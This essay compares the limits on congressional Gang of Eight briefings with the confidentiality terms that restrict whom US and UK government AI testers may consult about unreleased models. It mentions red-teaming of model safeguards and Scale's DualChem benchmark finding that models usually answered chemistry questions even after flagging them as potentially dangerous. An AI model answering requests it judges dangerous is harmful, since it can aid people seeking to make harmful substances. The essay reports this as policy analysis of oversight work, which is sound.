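The clause matters because Congress has made some disclosures a crime. Section 798 of title 18 of the US Code makes it an offence to pass classified information about communications intelligence to an "unauthorized person", meaning someone whom neither the President nor the head of a relevant agency has authorised to receive it. On its face, this could include a committee lawyer who has a top secret clearance but whom the NSA has not admitted to a particular programme. The section exempts information that a congressional committee lawfully demands, which is some help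 to a committee but less to a vice chairman acting alone. For secrets like the one Rockefeller heard, section 798 is probably the best legal argument for the ban, and it is a good reason to take the word "arguably" in the CRS finding seriously.

The Speech or Debate Clause does not stop either house from disciplining its own members. The 1976 resolution that created the Senate Intelligence Committee, reproduced in the committee's 1980 report, sets strict rules on publishing secrets. No member may release secret information before the committee votes to disclose it. The President then has five days to object. If he does, the committee may refer the matter to the full Senate, which decides after a closed session.

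The resolution is much more permissive about advice. It lets the committee give classified information to an employee, or to someone "engaged by contract or otherwise" to work for it, if that person swears to follow the Senate's rules and has a suitable security clearance. The committee determines the clearance in consultation with the Director of Central Intelligence. The Senate's rules thus plainly provided for cleared staff, and even hired outside experts, to see secret material. They would have stopped Rockefeller from asking an uncleared friend, but they did not obviously bar him from asking a cleared committee lawyer, which is the help he most wanted.

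### Why members comply anyway

The law professor Kathleen Clark argues in *Congress’s Right to Counsel in Intelligence Oversight* (2011) that congressional leaders have for decades accepted the executive branch's insistence that they keep certain information from their staff, even staff with high-level clearances. Clark wants the committees to adopt rules to "clarify" that leaders can share information with staff where oversight requires it, according to Point of Order's *Kathleen Clark on the “Right to Counsel” in Intelligence Oversight* (2011). The word "clarify" suggests that she thinks leaders already have this power. Leaders have had several practical reasons not to use it.

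The executive branch can give Congress less information after a leader breaks the ban. No statute specifies who must attend a Gang of Four briefing or how much detail officials must give. Section 503 names the eight offices for covert action briefings, so a President can't easily exclude one troublesome leader, but officials can still share less. The section also allows for cases in which the President gives no prior notice, provided that he informs the committees in a timely fashion and explains why he gave none. A leader who consulted a lawyer despite the ban might therefore get useful advice once but leave the committee less informed for years.

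A clearance doesn't solve this problem, because access to a secret also requires a "need to know", a decision that the person's work calls for that information. The Senate committee can get its lawyer a clearance, but the agency running the programme keeps the list of people admitted to it. If the lawyer isn't on the list, agency staff won't answer her questions, and her advice has to rely on what the senator remembers. Pelosi objected in 2006 that the executive branch was applying need-to-know to members of the committees themselves. According to Cumming, she argued that Congress should have its own version of the principle, under which the whole committee needs to know.

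Members also fear blame for leaks, with reason. In 1980, the year the Senate Intelligence Committee produced the Gang of Eight, news stories claimed to reveal secret plans for rescuing the hostages in Iran. The committee reported that its chairman then wrote to the FBI's director, urging him to "mobilize whatever forces are necessary" to investigate such disclosures. When something only eight members know appears in a newspaper, each of them is an obvious suspect, and a member who consulted nobody can defend themselves more easily than one who quietly told an aide.

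The way officials give the briefings also makes consultation unlikely, even without a rule against it. Former executive branch officials told the Congressional Research Service that they sometimes notified Gang of Eight members by secure telephone and often briefed them one at a time. It was unclear whether the members had ever asked to be briefed together.

Finally, the eight have little bargaining power unless they disclose what they were told. They can't veto a covert action, because under the 1980 law the President does not need Congress's approval. But they can influence funding. The CIA usually starts a covert action with money from a contingency fund that Congress replenishes every year, and the eight could press the two committees to stop replenishing it. As Erwin points out, they would have to tell the committees about the operation first, so their strongest legal means of influence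 depends on being free to do that. The sponsors of the 1980 law meant to leave that decision to the eight, but later leaders believed they weren't allowed to tell the committees.

### The attempt to change the rule

In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee tried to take the decision to limit briefings away from the President. Its version of the annual intelligence authorisation bill deleted the Gang of Eight provision and required each committee to write its own procedures. The President would have to brief every member of both committees unless a committee determined, under those procedures, that some members did not need access. The House committee wrote in its report that this placed the authority to limit briefings "with the committees, rather than the President".

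Members of the House committee proposed a milder alternative, under which its chair and senior minority member would decide together whether to grant a President's request for secrecy. If they disagreed, the request would be granted. The committee rejected this proposal. The Republican minority then objected that the version the committee adopted had no mechanism to make such decisions bipartisan or to settle a dispute with the President, who has constitutional powers in national security. They predicted "Constitutional gridlock", according to the Congressional Research Service. The second objection is serious, because the bill did not say what would happen if a committee voted to hear everything and a President refused to tell it.

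The bill would also have required the President to supply dissenting legal views about a covert action when officials had sought legal guidance on it. A briefed member who objected could have submitted the objection to the Director of National Intelligence, who would have had 48 hours to pass it to the President. These provisions might have helped someone in Rockefeller's position more than a larger audience would have. A non-lawyer can ask much better questions if he knows that government lawyers disagree and roughly why, and the second provision would at least have ensured that his letter reached the President.

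On 8 July 2009 the Obama administration said that the President's senior advisers would recommend a veto if the final bill kept the House's language. The Senate committee's bill kept the Gang of Eight and only tightened the reporting requirements around it, but the Congressional Research Service reported in January 2010 that Blair had indicated he would recommend vetoing those changes too. The House eventually accepted the Senate's version, and President Obama signed it on 7 October 2010.

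The 2010 law added the written reasons and the 180-day review. A President who keeps a finding restricted after the review must explain why. Under the text in the U.S. Code, this explanation goes only to the Gang of Eight, who already know about the finding, although Erwin describes it as going to every committee member. Each new explanation starts another 180 days, and the law sets no limit on how many times a President may renew the restriction. The other committee members learn that a restricted finding exists and get a general description of it, so they can at least press their leaders about it. The law also now expressly includes the legal basis of a covert action among the things a committee may request. The dissenting views and the 48-hour rule were left out of section 503.

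The 2010 changes do not address notes, staff or counsel. The Congressional Research Service had listed options that would have. Congress could have told the committees to write procedures letting the Gang of Eight take notes and consult each other more formally, or replaced the group with the four committee leaders and allowed them to consult staff. Both options were modest compared with the House's bill, and neither became law. Most of the dispute was over how many members the President had to tell and who decided.

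The new duties also apply only to covert action. At his CIA confirmation hearings in 2011, David Petraeus described them more broadly than the text does, saying that "any limited notification" required reconsideration within 180 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) found that Gang of Four briefings were still based on custom, and that officials use Gang of Eight notifications for some sensitive activities other than covert action, although the law does not provide for this. A vice chairman who learned of a secret collection programme in such a briefing, as Rockefeller did in 2003, would have no right under section 503 to written reasons or a 180-day review.

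## What do AI testing agreements say about outside specialists?

Officials have imposed the bans on members of Congress orally, while government AI testers have written agreements with the developers. Those agreements aren't public. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, a NIST spokesperson said the agency would not share them because of "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*.

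That reason may be good for some parts of an agreement but weak for others. How a company gives testers access to an unfinished model could well be a trade secret, but a standard clause about who may see confidential material usually isn't. NIST publishes such clauses in templates for its other agreements. It could have released the general terms and blacked out the technical ones.

In May 2026, NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said the parties to the earlier ones had renegotiated them to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Neither NIST nor the five companies appear to have published any of the agreements. According to the announcement, evaluators from across the government may take part in the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. NIST did not mention any role for specialists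 outside government.

The White House has also kept secret the testing framework that Executive Order 14409 called for. On 1 September 2026 the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to obtain the text. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that officials have shared the framework with selected AI companies but not with Congress or the public. It quotes an unnamed White House official, who reportedly told journalists in August that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group's summary of the case, objects that "tech experts outside of the executive branch" have no oversight of the process.

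The lawsuit has produced little so far. In September the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them except that two named officials were involved. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of 30 further records, including the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government refused despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

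The government cited FOIA's national security exemption, among other grounds, for withholding the framework. That exemption covers only classified information, which is hard to reconcile with what the official reportedly said in August. He may have been speaking loosely, or the government may have since classified some of the text. If it has, testers could not show outside scientists the rule against consulting them.

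Another 28 of the withheld records are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release. Bot Mutiny reports that the government says it withheld them because it derived the list of partners from the companies' confidential customer lists. This suggests that most outsiders with early access are customers who want to use the model or defend against it, and that officials did not choose them for their ability to help judge it.

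Winning the lawsuit might not reveal CAISI's agreements, because NIST is not a defendant and Protect Democracy has asked for records of the White House framework and a related cybersecurity programme. The framework is only seven pages long, so it probably leaves much of the detail to the agreements with each developer.

### The consortium template

The closest public text is a December 2023 template for a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the contract a federal laboratory uses to work with a company or other outside body. NIST wrote it for the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that help NIST develop ways to measure AI.

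Clause 4.6 of the template requires a separate agreement for testing for national security purposes. This includes CAISI's tests of what models can do in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, so the template is only a guide to the agreements that govern them. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, also separate the consortium's work from testing. Members who describe the consortium in public must use prescribed wording, which includes a statement that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium".

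The template is also out of date, even for the consortium. NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026 and has sent the original members amendments to their CRADAs. The 2023 text still shows what terms NIST was offering AI companies a few months before it signed the first testing agreements. Those agreements are more likely to be stricter than the template, because developers often supply models with their safeguards removed, but they could be looser, for example if a company accepted a list of outside reviewers in advance.

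Clause 4.1, the most important one for consultation, bars NIST from disclosing a company's proprietary information outside the government without the company's written consent. Under this clause, a tester can show such information to a colleague at another federal agency, but she needs the company's written consent before she shows it to a professor. Spoken approval from an engineer at the company is not enough, and neither is the professor's promise to keep the information secret.

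This clause bans consultation unless the company whose product is being tested consents. Under the same clause, Rockefeller could have consulted a lawyer about the surveillance programme, but only with the NSA's written consent.

Under clause 3.4, NIST's contractors may receive information for their work, but they may receive proprietary information only if they make their own agreement with the company. Even if NIST hires a biologist as a contractor, she therefore needs a second contract to see that information, and the company has no obligation to sign one. The company can also ask for terms such as a right to review anything she later publishes, and it can delay her access by negotiating.

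The companies have a sensible reason to want such an agreement. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) runs consortia under a similar contract, the *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement*, in which NIST disclaims responsibility for its contractors' conduct. A company that accepts this term has no claim against NIST if a contractor's employee leaks the company's secrets, so it would want a claim against the contractor.

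Clause 4.2 deals separately with the other members of the consortium. Some are universities and research groups with experts NIST might want to consult, but joining the consortium doesn't make them part of the government. Others are companies that compete with each other and wouldn't want NIST to share their secrets with their rivals.

Clause 4.3 preserves communications to Congress and whistleblowing. A tester who believed that a company or her own agency was hiding a serious danger could report it to a congressional committee or an inspector general without asking the company. This protection is important, but it is of limited use to a tester who needs advice. A similar clause in another NIST contract, the *ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) Data Transfer Agreement*, lists reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A tester who can't judge a model's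 answer doesn't know whether it poses such a danger. She could tell a committee that she is unsure, but its members would also need a biologist to help them judge the answer.

### The law behind the contracts

A tester who ignored these clauses would risk criminal charges as well as a contract dispute. The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information learned through their work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. It covers trade secrets and, more broadly, information about a company's "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus". The maximum penalty is a fine and a year in prison, and anyone convicted must also lose their job. Prosecutions seem to be rare, but few government scientists would want to risk one by consulting an outside specialist.

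The Act mainly binds federal officers and employees. University scientists ordinarily aren't federal employees, and neither are most contractors' staff. Once they have the information, the company has to rely on whatever they have signed, which is probably another reason for clause 3.4.

Companies can also act before a disclosure. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company can't sue under the Trade Secrets Act, but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to disclose the company's information. If CAISI announced that it would send a model's answers to a university, the developer could ask a court to stop it.

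A second statute, 15 U.S.C. § 3710a(c)(7), applies specifically to CRADAs. It bars a federal laboratory from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from its partner, with no time limit and no exception for seeking expert advice. If the research itself produces information that would have been confidential had it come from the partner, the laboratory's director may choose to protect it for up to five years.

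This statute may not cover CAISI's tests, because the testing agreements may not be CRADAs. Nextgov/FCW described the 2024 agreements as memorandums of understanding, and NIST has not disclosed the legal form of the newer ones. The Trade Secrets Act applies whether or not the agreements are CRADAs.

Neither statute mentions consultation. A government lawyer could argue that showing a page to a scientist who has promised secrecy does not count as disclosure, because the information remains secret. The argument has some force, since both laws exist mainly to keep business secrets from competitors and the public. But NIST does not seem to rely on it, because clause 3.4 does not let contractors see proprietary information just by promising NIST secrecy. They need a separate agreement with the company.

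Executive Order 14409 adds requirements for some models. Section 3(b)(ii), as printed in the Federal Register, lets developers give the government early access subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, "insider-risk", intellectual property protection, "use" and "nondisclosure". The order does not define "appropriate" or specify whether an outside specialist could ever see the material. The limit on "use" may matter as much as the one on "nondisclosure", because it could restrict what testers do with a model as well as whom they tell. "Insider-risk" requirements presumably reduce the number of government employees with access, and so the number of colleagues a tester can ask.

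Section 3(a), on classified benchmarking of models' cyber capabilities, allows officials to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". Section 3(b) has no such provision for what officials learn from early access. The difference may be deliberate, since both sections are in the same order, but it could also be a drafting accident.

The order's nondisclosure wording covers only "covered frontier models", which officials identify by their cyber capabilities. A model that is exceptional only at biology might not qualify, and CAISI's agreement with the developer would then be the main source of restrictions. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company would have to rely on its agreement or on the statutes.

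### Is a model's answer proprietary?

When testers want advice, it is usually about something the model wrote. A model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are clearly the developer's confidential property, but the status of its answers is less obvious. The template has one clause for proprietary information and another, 4.4, for research results, and a model's answer could reasonably fall under either.

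The company can argue that its own product wrote the text, and that the text reveals commercially valuable information about what an unreleased model can do. The opposing argument is that the text is closer to a measurement than to something the company handed over, because it did not exist until a government employee typed in a question from a test that she or her colleagues had designed. The distinction matters if the agreement is a CRADA, because the statute requires the laboratory to protect information it obtains from the company but lets it choose whether to protect information the research produces.

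NIST has chosen openness in at least one AI testing agreement. Its ARIA programme tests chatbots on everyday tasks such as planning meals and discussing television programmes without revealing the plot. Under the programme's agreement, the developer's access credentials and connecting software are proprietary, but the chatbot's replies are "Non-Proprietary Data". Contractors receive the replies, and trained assessors score them. NIST may publish the replies in anonymised form or share them with other developers in the programme. A developer can stop further testing by withdrawing, but NIST may still use the replies it already has.

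On those terms, NIST could show an anonymised reply to any scientist. But the agreement excludes testing for "operational, oversight, reporting, or certification purposes", and a leaked meal plan would do a developer little harm. The agreement shows that NIST is willing to write a contract that lets it share a model's answers with outside experts, though it is only weak evidence that a company would sign such a contract for tests of dangerous capabilities.

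The NCCoE agreement, by contrast, defines proprietary information to include "data created under" the agreement. If a testing agreement used similar wording, the company would have a strong case that the model's answers were its own confidential information, even though the government's questions had produced them. Whether CAISI's testers can show an answer to an outsider may depend on the exact wording of a definition that the public has not seen. Unless the agreement clearly allows sharing, a tester would be wise to treat the answers as proprietary.

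### The British memoranda

Britain has published its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but they are much less detailed than the American template. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes UK AISI, made both agreements. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to continue researching what AI systems can do and the security risks they create, through Anthropic's partnership with UK AISI. Most of the document is about public services and economic growth. It mentions universities only as organisations that might benefit from Anthropic's tools.

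Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), OpenAI and UK AISI may develop "a new technical information sharing programme", and the two sides may work to deepen knowledge "across government" of how models' capabilities and risks are changing. This fits the American pattern, in which officials can share information with other officials. The memorandum doesn't cover what UK AISI may show to a scientist outside government.

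Both memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, and both are "without prejudice to any binding agreements". They therefore neither prevent UK AISI from consulting a university scientist nor allow it to do so against a company's wishes. Any enforceable confidentiality terms would have to be in separate agreements, which the memoranda allow for but do not describe.

English law gives companies some protection even without a contract. Since *Coco v A. N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd* (1969), courts have asked whether the information was confidential, whether the recipient obtained it in circumstances that implied a duty to keep it confidential, and whether the recipient used it without authority. An unreleased model's answers would probably meet the first two conditions, but the third is more doubtful. If a company gives UK AISI a model to judge its risks, asking a biologist for help, under a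 promise of secrecy, is arguably an authorised use. A British tester might therefore have slightly more freedom than an American one under clause 4.1, unless a contract removes it.

### A question for a university biologist

Suppose a CAISI tester is examining an unreleased model with reduced safeguards. She asks it a question about laboratory biology and gets a long, confident answer. Her training is in machine learning, and she can't tell whether the answer is correct or whether it goes beyond what a student could find in a library. She knows a university scientist who could probably tell her within an hour. Suppose also that the developer's testing agreement has the same terms as the consortium template and that nothing in the test is classified. If anything were, the scientist would also need a security clearance, regardless of the company's view.

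Clause 4.1 forbids her from emailing him the answer without the company's written consent if the answer is proprietary, and she has to assume that it is. Giving him a login to question the model himself would be a clearer breach, since he would then have access to the unreleased product.

Clause 4.1 protects information, so it could still cover the email if she removed the company's name and put the answer in her own words, though the email would look less sensitive. The scientist would also know where she works and could guess that a model had written something similar.

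If every step in the answer is already in a textbook, she could argue that she is free to discuss those steps with anyone. But she doesn't know which steps are in textbooks, and this is largely what she wants the scientist to tell her. Even if all the steps are published, the company may be entitled to keep the model's ability to combine them correctly confidential until release.

Next she might ask her managers to hire him. He would still need his own agreement with the company under clause 3.4 before he could read the answer. NIST's contracting staff might take weeks to hire him, and the company's lawyers might take longer. If the model came under the executive order, the government might get it no more than 30 days before the trusted partners did.

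Joining the consortium would be even slower, and it wouldn't solve the problem because the consortium doesn't evaluate commercial products. According to the NIST FAQs, individuals can't join, so his university would have to submit a letter of interest, pass NIST's screening and sign a CRADA. If the university is already a member, NIST must still add his name to its agreement before he takes part, even if he only wants to help informally. NIST is restarting the consortium's group on chemical and biological security, where members are to share ideas about how to measure AI in those fields. That group would be a useful place for the tester to ask about methods, but not about this model's answer.

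Her remaining option is to ask the company. She would have to write to it, name the scientist, identify the passages he would see and propose terms of secrecy. The company might well agree, especially if it is worried about the answer too. It might instead offer one of its own advisers, who could be just as expert but would not be independent. Or it might refuse or delay, and the template's clauses on proprietary information set no standard that a refusal has to meet. In any case, the company would learn from her request which answer worried the government and what the government's staff could not judge.

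While she waits, she can ask the scientist general questions, such as what mistakes beginners make in this area of biology, which skills people normally have to learn in person, and how he would tell competent instructions from ones that only sound competent. Clause 4.1 does not apply to these questions because they disclose nothing that the company gave her or that its model wrote.

But she has to keep her questions general, even though specific ones would help her most. If she asks whether a particular change to a particular method would work, she may have passed on the most important part of the answer. The risk grows with each question, because someone who receives ten narrow questions in a week can work out a good deal about the text that prompted them.

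The scientist might reply that most beginners fail because they can't recognise when an early step has gone wrong, and that written instructions seldom help with this. She can then check the model's answer for advice on recognising such failures. If she finds some, she still won't know whether it is correct.

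## Whom can government AI testers consult in practice?

Rockefeller couldn't take his question even to a cleared lawyer on his committee's staff. A CAISI tester who gets a puzzling answer from an unreleased model can ask her teammates, the company that built it and probably specialists in other federal agencies. Consulting anyone else is likely to require the company's consent, a contract or a security clearance. In 2026 the Trump administration changed whom testers could consult. It gave the National Security Agency a larger role in testing, reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings and, for a few weeks, asked American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had tested them.

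The evidence for this section comes from official announcements, orders, letters and news reports. None of them quotes a current or former tester who wanted to consult someone and couldn't. They contain nothing comparable to Rockefeller's letter, and they don't show how often the problem comes up.

### Teammates and other agencies

A tester can most easily consult teammates, because they work under the same agreement with the developer. How much they can help depends on whom the institute has hired. UK AISI has researchers in several areas of security, including adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs that make a model misbehave, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded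 government-backed AI body. CAISI is small, so an American tester is less likely to have a colleague with the right expertise.

When CAISI's own staff can't answer a question, the main documented route is the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. CAISI convenes the taskforce, which NIST describes as a group of experts from different agencies who focus on AI and national security. Evaluators from other agencies who take part in CAISI's tests regularly give feedback through it. When NIST launched the taskforce in November 2024, its members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health.

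If CAISI's agreements resemble the consortium template, the tester can show a model's answer to someone at another federal agency without asking the developer. A government scientist who works on dangerous viruses could perhaps read it the same day and tell her most of what she had hoped to learn from the university biologist. Rockefeller had no comparable option. But NIST has published little about how the taskforce works, and "feedback" might mean comments on a finished evaluation rather than quick answers during one. It is also unclear who the members are now and whether each can see every developer's material.

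Scientists at the Energy Department's national laboratories may be harder to consult than they seem. Ten of the laboratories joined the taskforce at the start, and they employ the kind of chemists and biologists a tester would want. But contractors run nearly all of these laboratories, so a laboratory scientist may count as a contractor's employee. Under the consortium template, she would then need her own agreement with the developer before reading anything proprietary.

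The number of officials who know frontier models well is probably growing. Three days after signing Executive Order 14409, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. People who use such models every day could tell a tester whether an answer is unusual for that kind of model, but they would be less help in deciding whether a laboratory method works.

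### The developer's own staff

The company already knows its own secrets, so a tester can discuss them with its engineers without breaching confidentiality. The engineers can also answer questions that nobody else can. If a model produces a detailed protocol, for example, they may be able to check whether the training data contained something very similar, which would suggest that the model had repeated the method rather than worked it out.

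The UK AI Security Institute works closely with companies to find weaknesses in their models' safeguards, and it reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it tools and details of their safeguards that they had not made public. The Congressional Research Service says companies that join the 2026 testing framework may face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. It isn't clear whether any agreement obliges a company to answer.

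The drawback, as for Rockefeller with the NSA, is that the tester gets her answers from the people whose work she is checking. How serious this is depends on what she asks. If she has found a way around a model's safeguards, the company usually wants to fix the problem too, so its engineers have good reason to help her understand it. If she asks whether the model is dangerous enough to hold back, the company has money at stake in the answer. Its biologists may be excellent and honest, but she can't check their advice unless she can consult a biologist outside the company.

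### Contractors and companies that build tests

CAISI can hire outside expertise. For example, it arranged for Signature Science to test models' chemical and biological capabilities. It also works with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) that the two announced in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the first subject. In October 2026 Scale published the resulting set of 600 questions, called DualChem, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

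DualChem tests models with realistic questions whose answers could help someone make either a useful substance or a dangerous one, whereas earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models, which generally got about half the answers right. The best got roughly 67%. Scale also found that models usually answered questions even when they had flagged them as potentially dangerous.

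With a test like this, a chemist helps decide what counts as a good answer before anyone runs the model. The tester can then presumably score an unreleased model without sending its answers to an outsider. Scale also keeps the questions from developers, so that a model can't do well merely because it has seen them in training. But the chemist's advice covers only the questions in the test. If a model gives an unexpected method during a conversation, the tester again needs someone who can understand it.

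FedScoop does not report whether Scale's experts have read answers from any unreleased model. Some developers might object if CAISI asked to share such answers with them. Meta, which builds its own models, bought nearly half of Scale in 2025, so a rival would have reason to keep its unfinished work away from Scale. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions itself. That division of labour is sensible, but it leaves CAISI's staff to judge whether a score is alarming.

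### The British institute

UK AISI is the outside body most likely to understand an American tester's problem, because its staff do the same job for the British government. The US and UK institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 and published the results.

In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of a longer collaboration with the AI Security Institute and CAISI. Researchers from both institutes looked for vulnerabilities in the companies' systems and helped fix them. The AI Security Institute said the collaboration was meant partly to help developers and partly to give governments a better understanding of the risks. It called the work with CAISI a success and credited much of its value to the companies' "in-depth model access".

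This is the clearest documented case of government testers sharing expertise beyond one government. Under a clause like the one in the consortium template, a CAISI tester would need a company's written consent to share its secrets with UK AISI, which is outside the US government. Here the companies were already working with both institutes, so they had less reason to object. The institute's account does not describe how the exchange worked. CAISI and UK AISI may have passed a company's confidential details directly to each other, or each may have dealt with the company separately and compared only general methods. The account also does not mention scientists from outside the two governments.

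The collaboration also concerned safeguards, which staff at both institutes study. It is weaker evidence that a British biologist could help with a CAISI tester's protocol, although the institutes' shared interest in the subject makes that plausible.

### Academics and the halt to CAISI's reports

University scientists can help CAISI design methods through the NIST consortium, and they can answer general questions. It isn't clear whether CAISI has ever asked one to read an unreleased model's answers. Until June 2026, academics could also read what the testers published. Someone who knew the subject might notice that a test was too easy or that the testers had misread a result, and could write to them about it. CAISI didn't have to disclose anything further or decide beforehand whom to ask.

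Days after the executive order, news broke that the administration had asked CAISI to stop issuing public reports of its model assessments (Hickok, 2026, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*). Without those reports, specialists can't comment on the findings or help with what the testers found difficult.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter of 26 June to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd argued that open findings benefit later researchers, and that CAISI's work helps research organisations outside government to understand frontier AI. He pointed out that CAISI had evaluated models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and warned businesses about security flaws. He praised the NSA's expertise in cybersecurity, and asked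 that CAISI continue its work alongside the intelligence agencies and that the administration allow it to publish "to the extent possible".

The amount of advice lost because of the halt depends on what CAISI would have published. DeepSeek releases its models' weights, so outside researchers could repeat CAISI's tests and dispute the results. They had fewer chances to do so with unreleased American models. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, so outsiders could not expect reports such as the one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the parties chose to publish. Scale's release of DualChem in October shows that work done with CAISI could still reach chemists through a partner company, though outside chemists learn little from Scale's results about what CAISI's own testers concluded.

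### Testing behind a security clearance

Executive Order 14409 moved part of the work into classified settings. When the NSA's director decides whether a model crosses the classified threshold for cyber capabilities, the order says the director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. NIST's director is among the officials who advise on designing the process, but is not on the list for decisions about particular models. The NSA director could presumably still ask CAISI for its view, but the order doesn't require it.

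The instruction is to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which Budd took to mean that the NSA's director decides when to share them. Under the text, the director decides which models are covered, but it is unclear whether he also decides when to share assessments. That decision may belong to the departments that jointly run the process. A tester who wanted to show an assessment to a university researcher would first have to find out whose permission she needed.

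Classification could also cut a government tester off from people she could otherwise have consulted. Hickok points out that even a model's developers might not learn how the government had judged it if they lack security clearances. The engineer who best understands why a model behaved strangely in a test could then be barred from knowing what the test was. She adds that academic researchers will have no way to know what the threshold is, how officials set it or whether they apply it consistently. Hickok accepts that publishing the benchmark would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can't detect.

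The change may be an improvement for a cleared tester with a question about hacking. The NSA has many of the country's best specialists in the subject, and DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency is taking a key role in the voluntary testing programme. If the NSA gets the access it wants, its staff will have used the same models as CAISI's staff, so a tester won't have to describe a strange result to someone who has never used the model. The order helps a tester with a question about biological viruses much less, because the classified process covers only cyber capabilities.

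### Companies with early access

Some people outside government get access to unreleased models. A tester would disclose less by consulting one of them than by consulting a stranger, since they already know the model exists and can see what it does. Until mid-2026, developers chose these early users themselves. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a group of partners under Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar scheme called Daybreak. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and other bodies got access. A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve companies' releases.

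Government records support part of CNBC's account. The messages that identify approved "trusted partners" to AI companies run from 25 June to 17 September, according to Bot Mutiny. Officials therefore started clearing partners for early access more than a month before 31 July, the date on the testing framework.

The executive order has the government and developers select partners together to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, and officials could use this power to bring in expertise. An engineer at a water company with early access might be well placed to judge whether a flaw the model found could damage a treatment plant. The order also sets up a clearinghouse in which government, AI companies and infrastructure operators check software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. A tester might be able to send the flaw there for checking, even if she couldn't discuss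 the model that found it.

Whether she may do either is unknown because the terms are secret. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the tests it would use or when companies would begin using it. Protect Democracy requested the records four days later. It then sued, and in mid-September narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for joining the clearinghouse, the identities of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the arrangements.

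The government's refusal on 30 October left all four questions open. The 60 pages it withheld included a draft executive order, which it offered as the record of its legal authority. In its letter, the government warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". According to Bot Mutiny, none of the withheld records is described as terms for joining the clearinghouse. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal in the documents it reviewed by early November. Until a court orders disclosure or the White House changes its mind, scientists outside government can't tell whether the framework includes a role for them.

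### The request to keep models from British testers

In September 2026 the administration tried to delay British testers' access to new American models. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Kelly. Two days later *Politico* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold their new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

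A senior US official told *Politico* that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's record of testing models before release, unless American agencies had gone first each time. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, making it available only to a set of American organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access, according to Stan. In its announcement of the model, Anthropic described coordinating with the US government to bring in more domestic and international partners.

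The effect differed between the models. Once a company puts a model on sale, testers can try it like any other customer, though without the reduced safeguards and internal details that a developer can provide. British testers could not even do that with Mythos 5.1. Formally, the request only put American agencies ahead of British ones, but a delay of a few weeks can use up the whole period before release. The request also affected American testers, because if CAISI's staff had seen something odd in one of these models, their British counterparts could not have told them whether they had seen the same thing.

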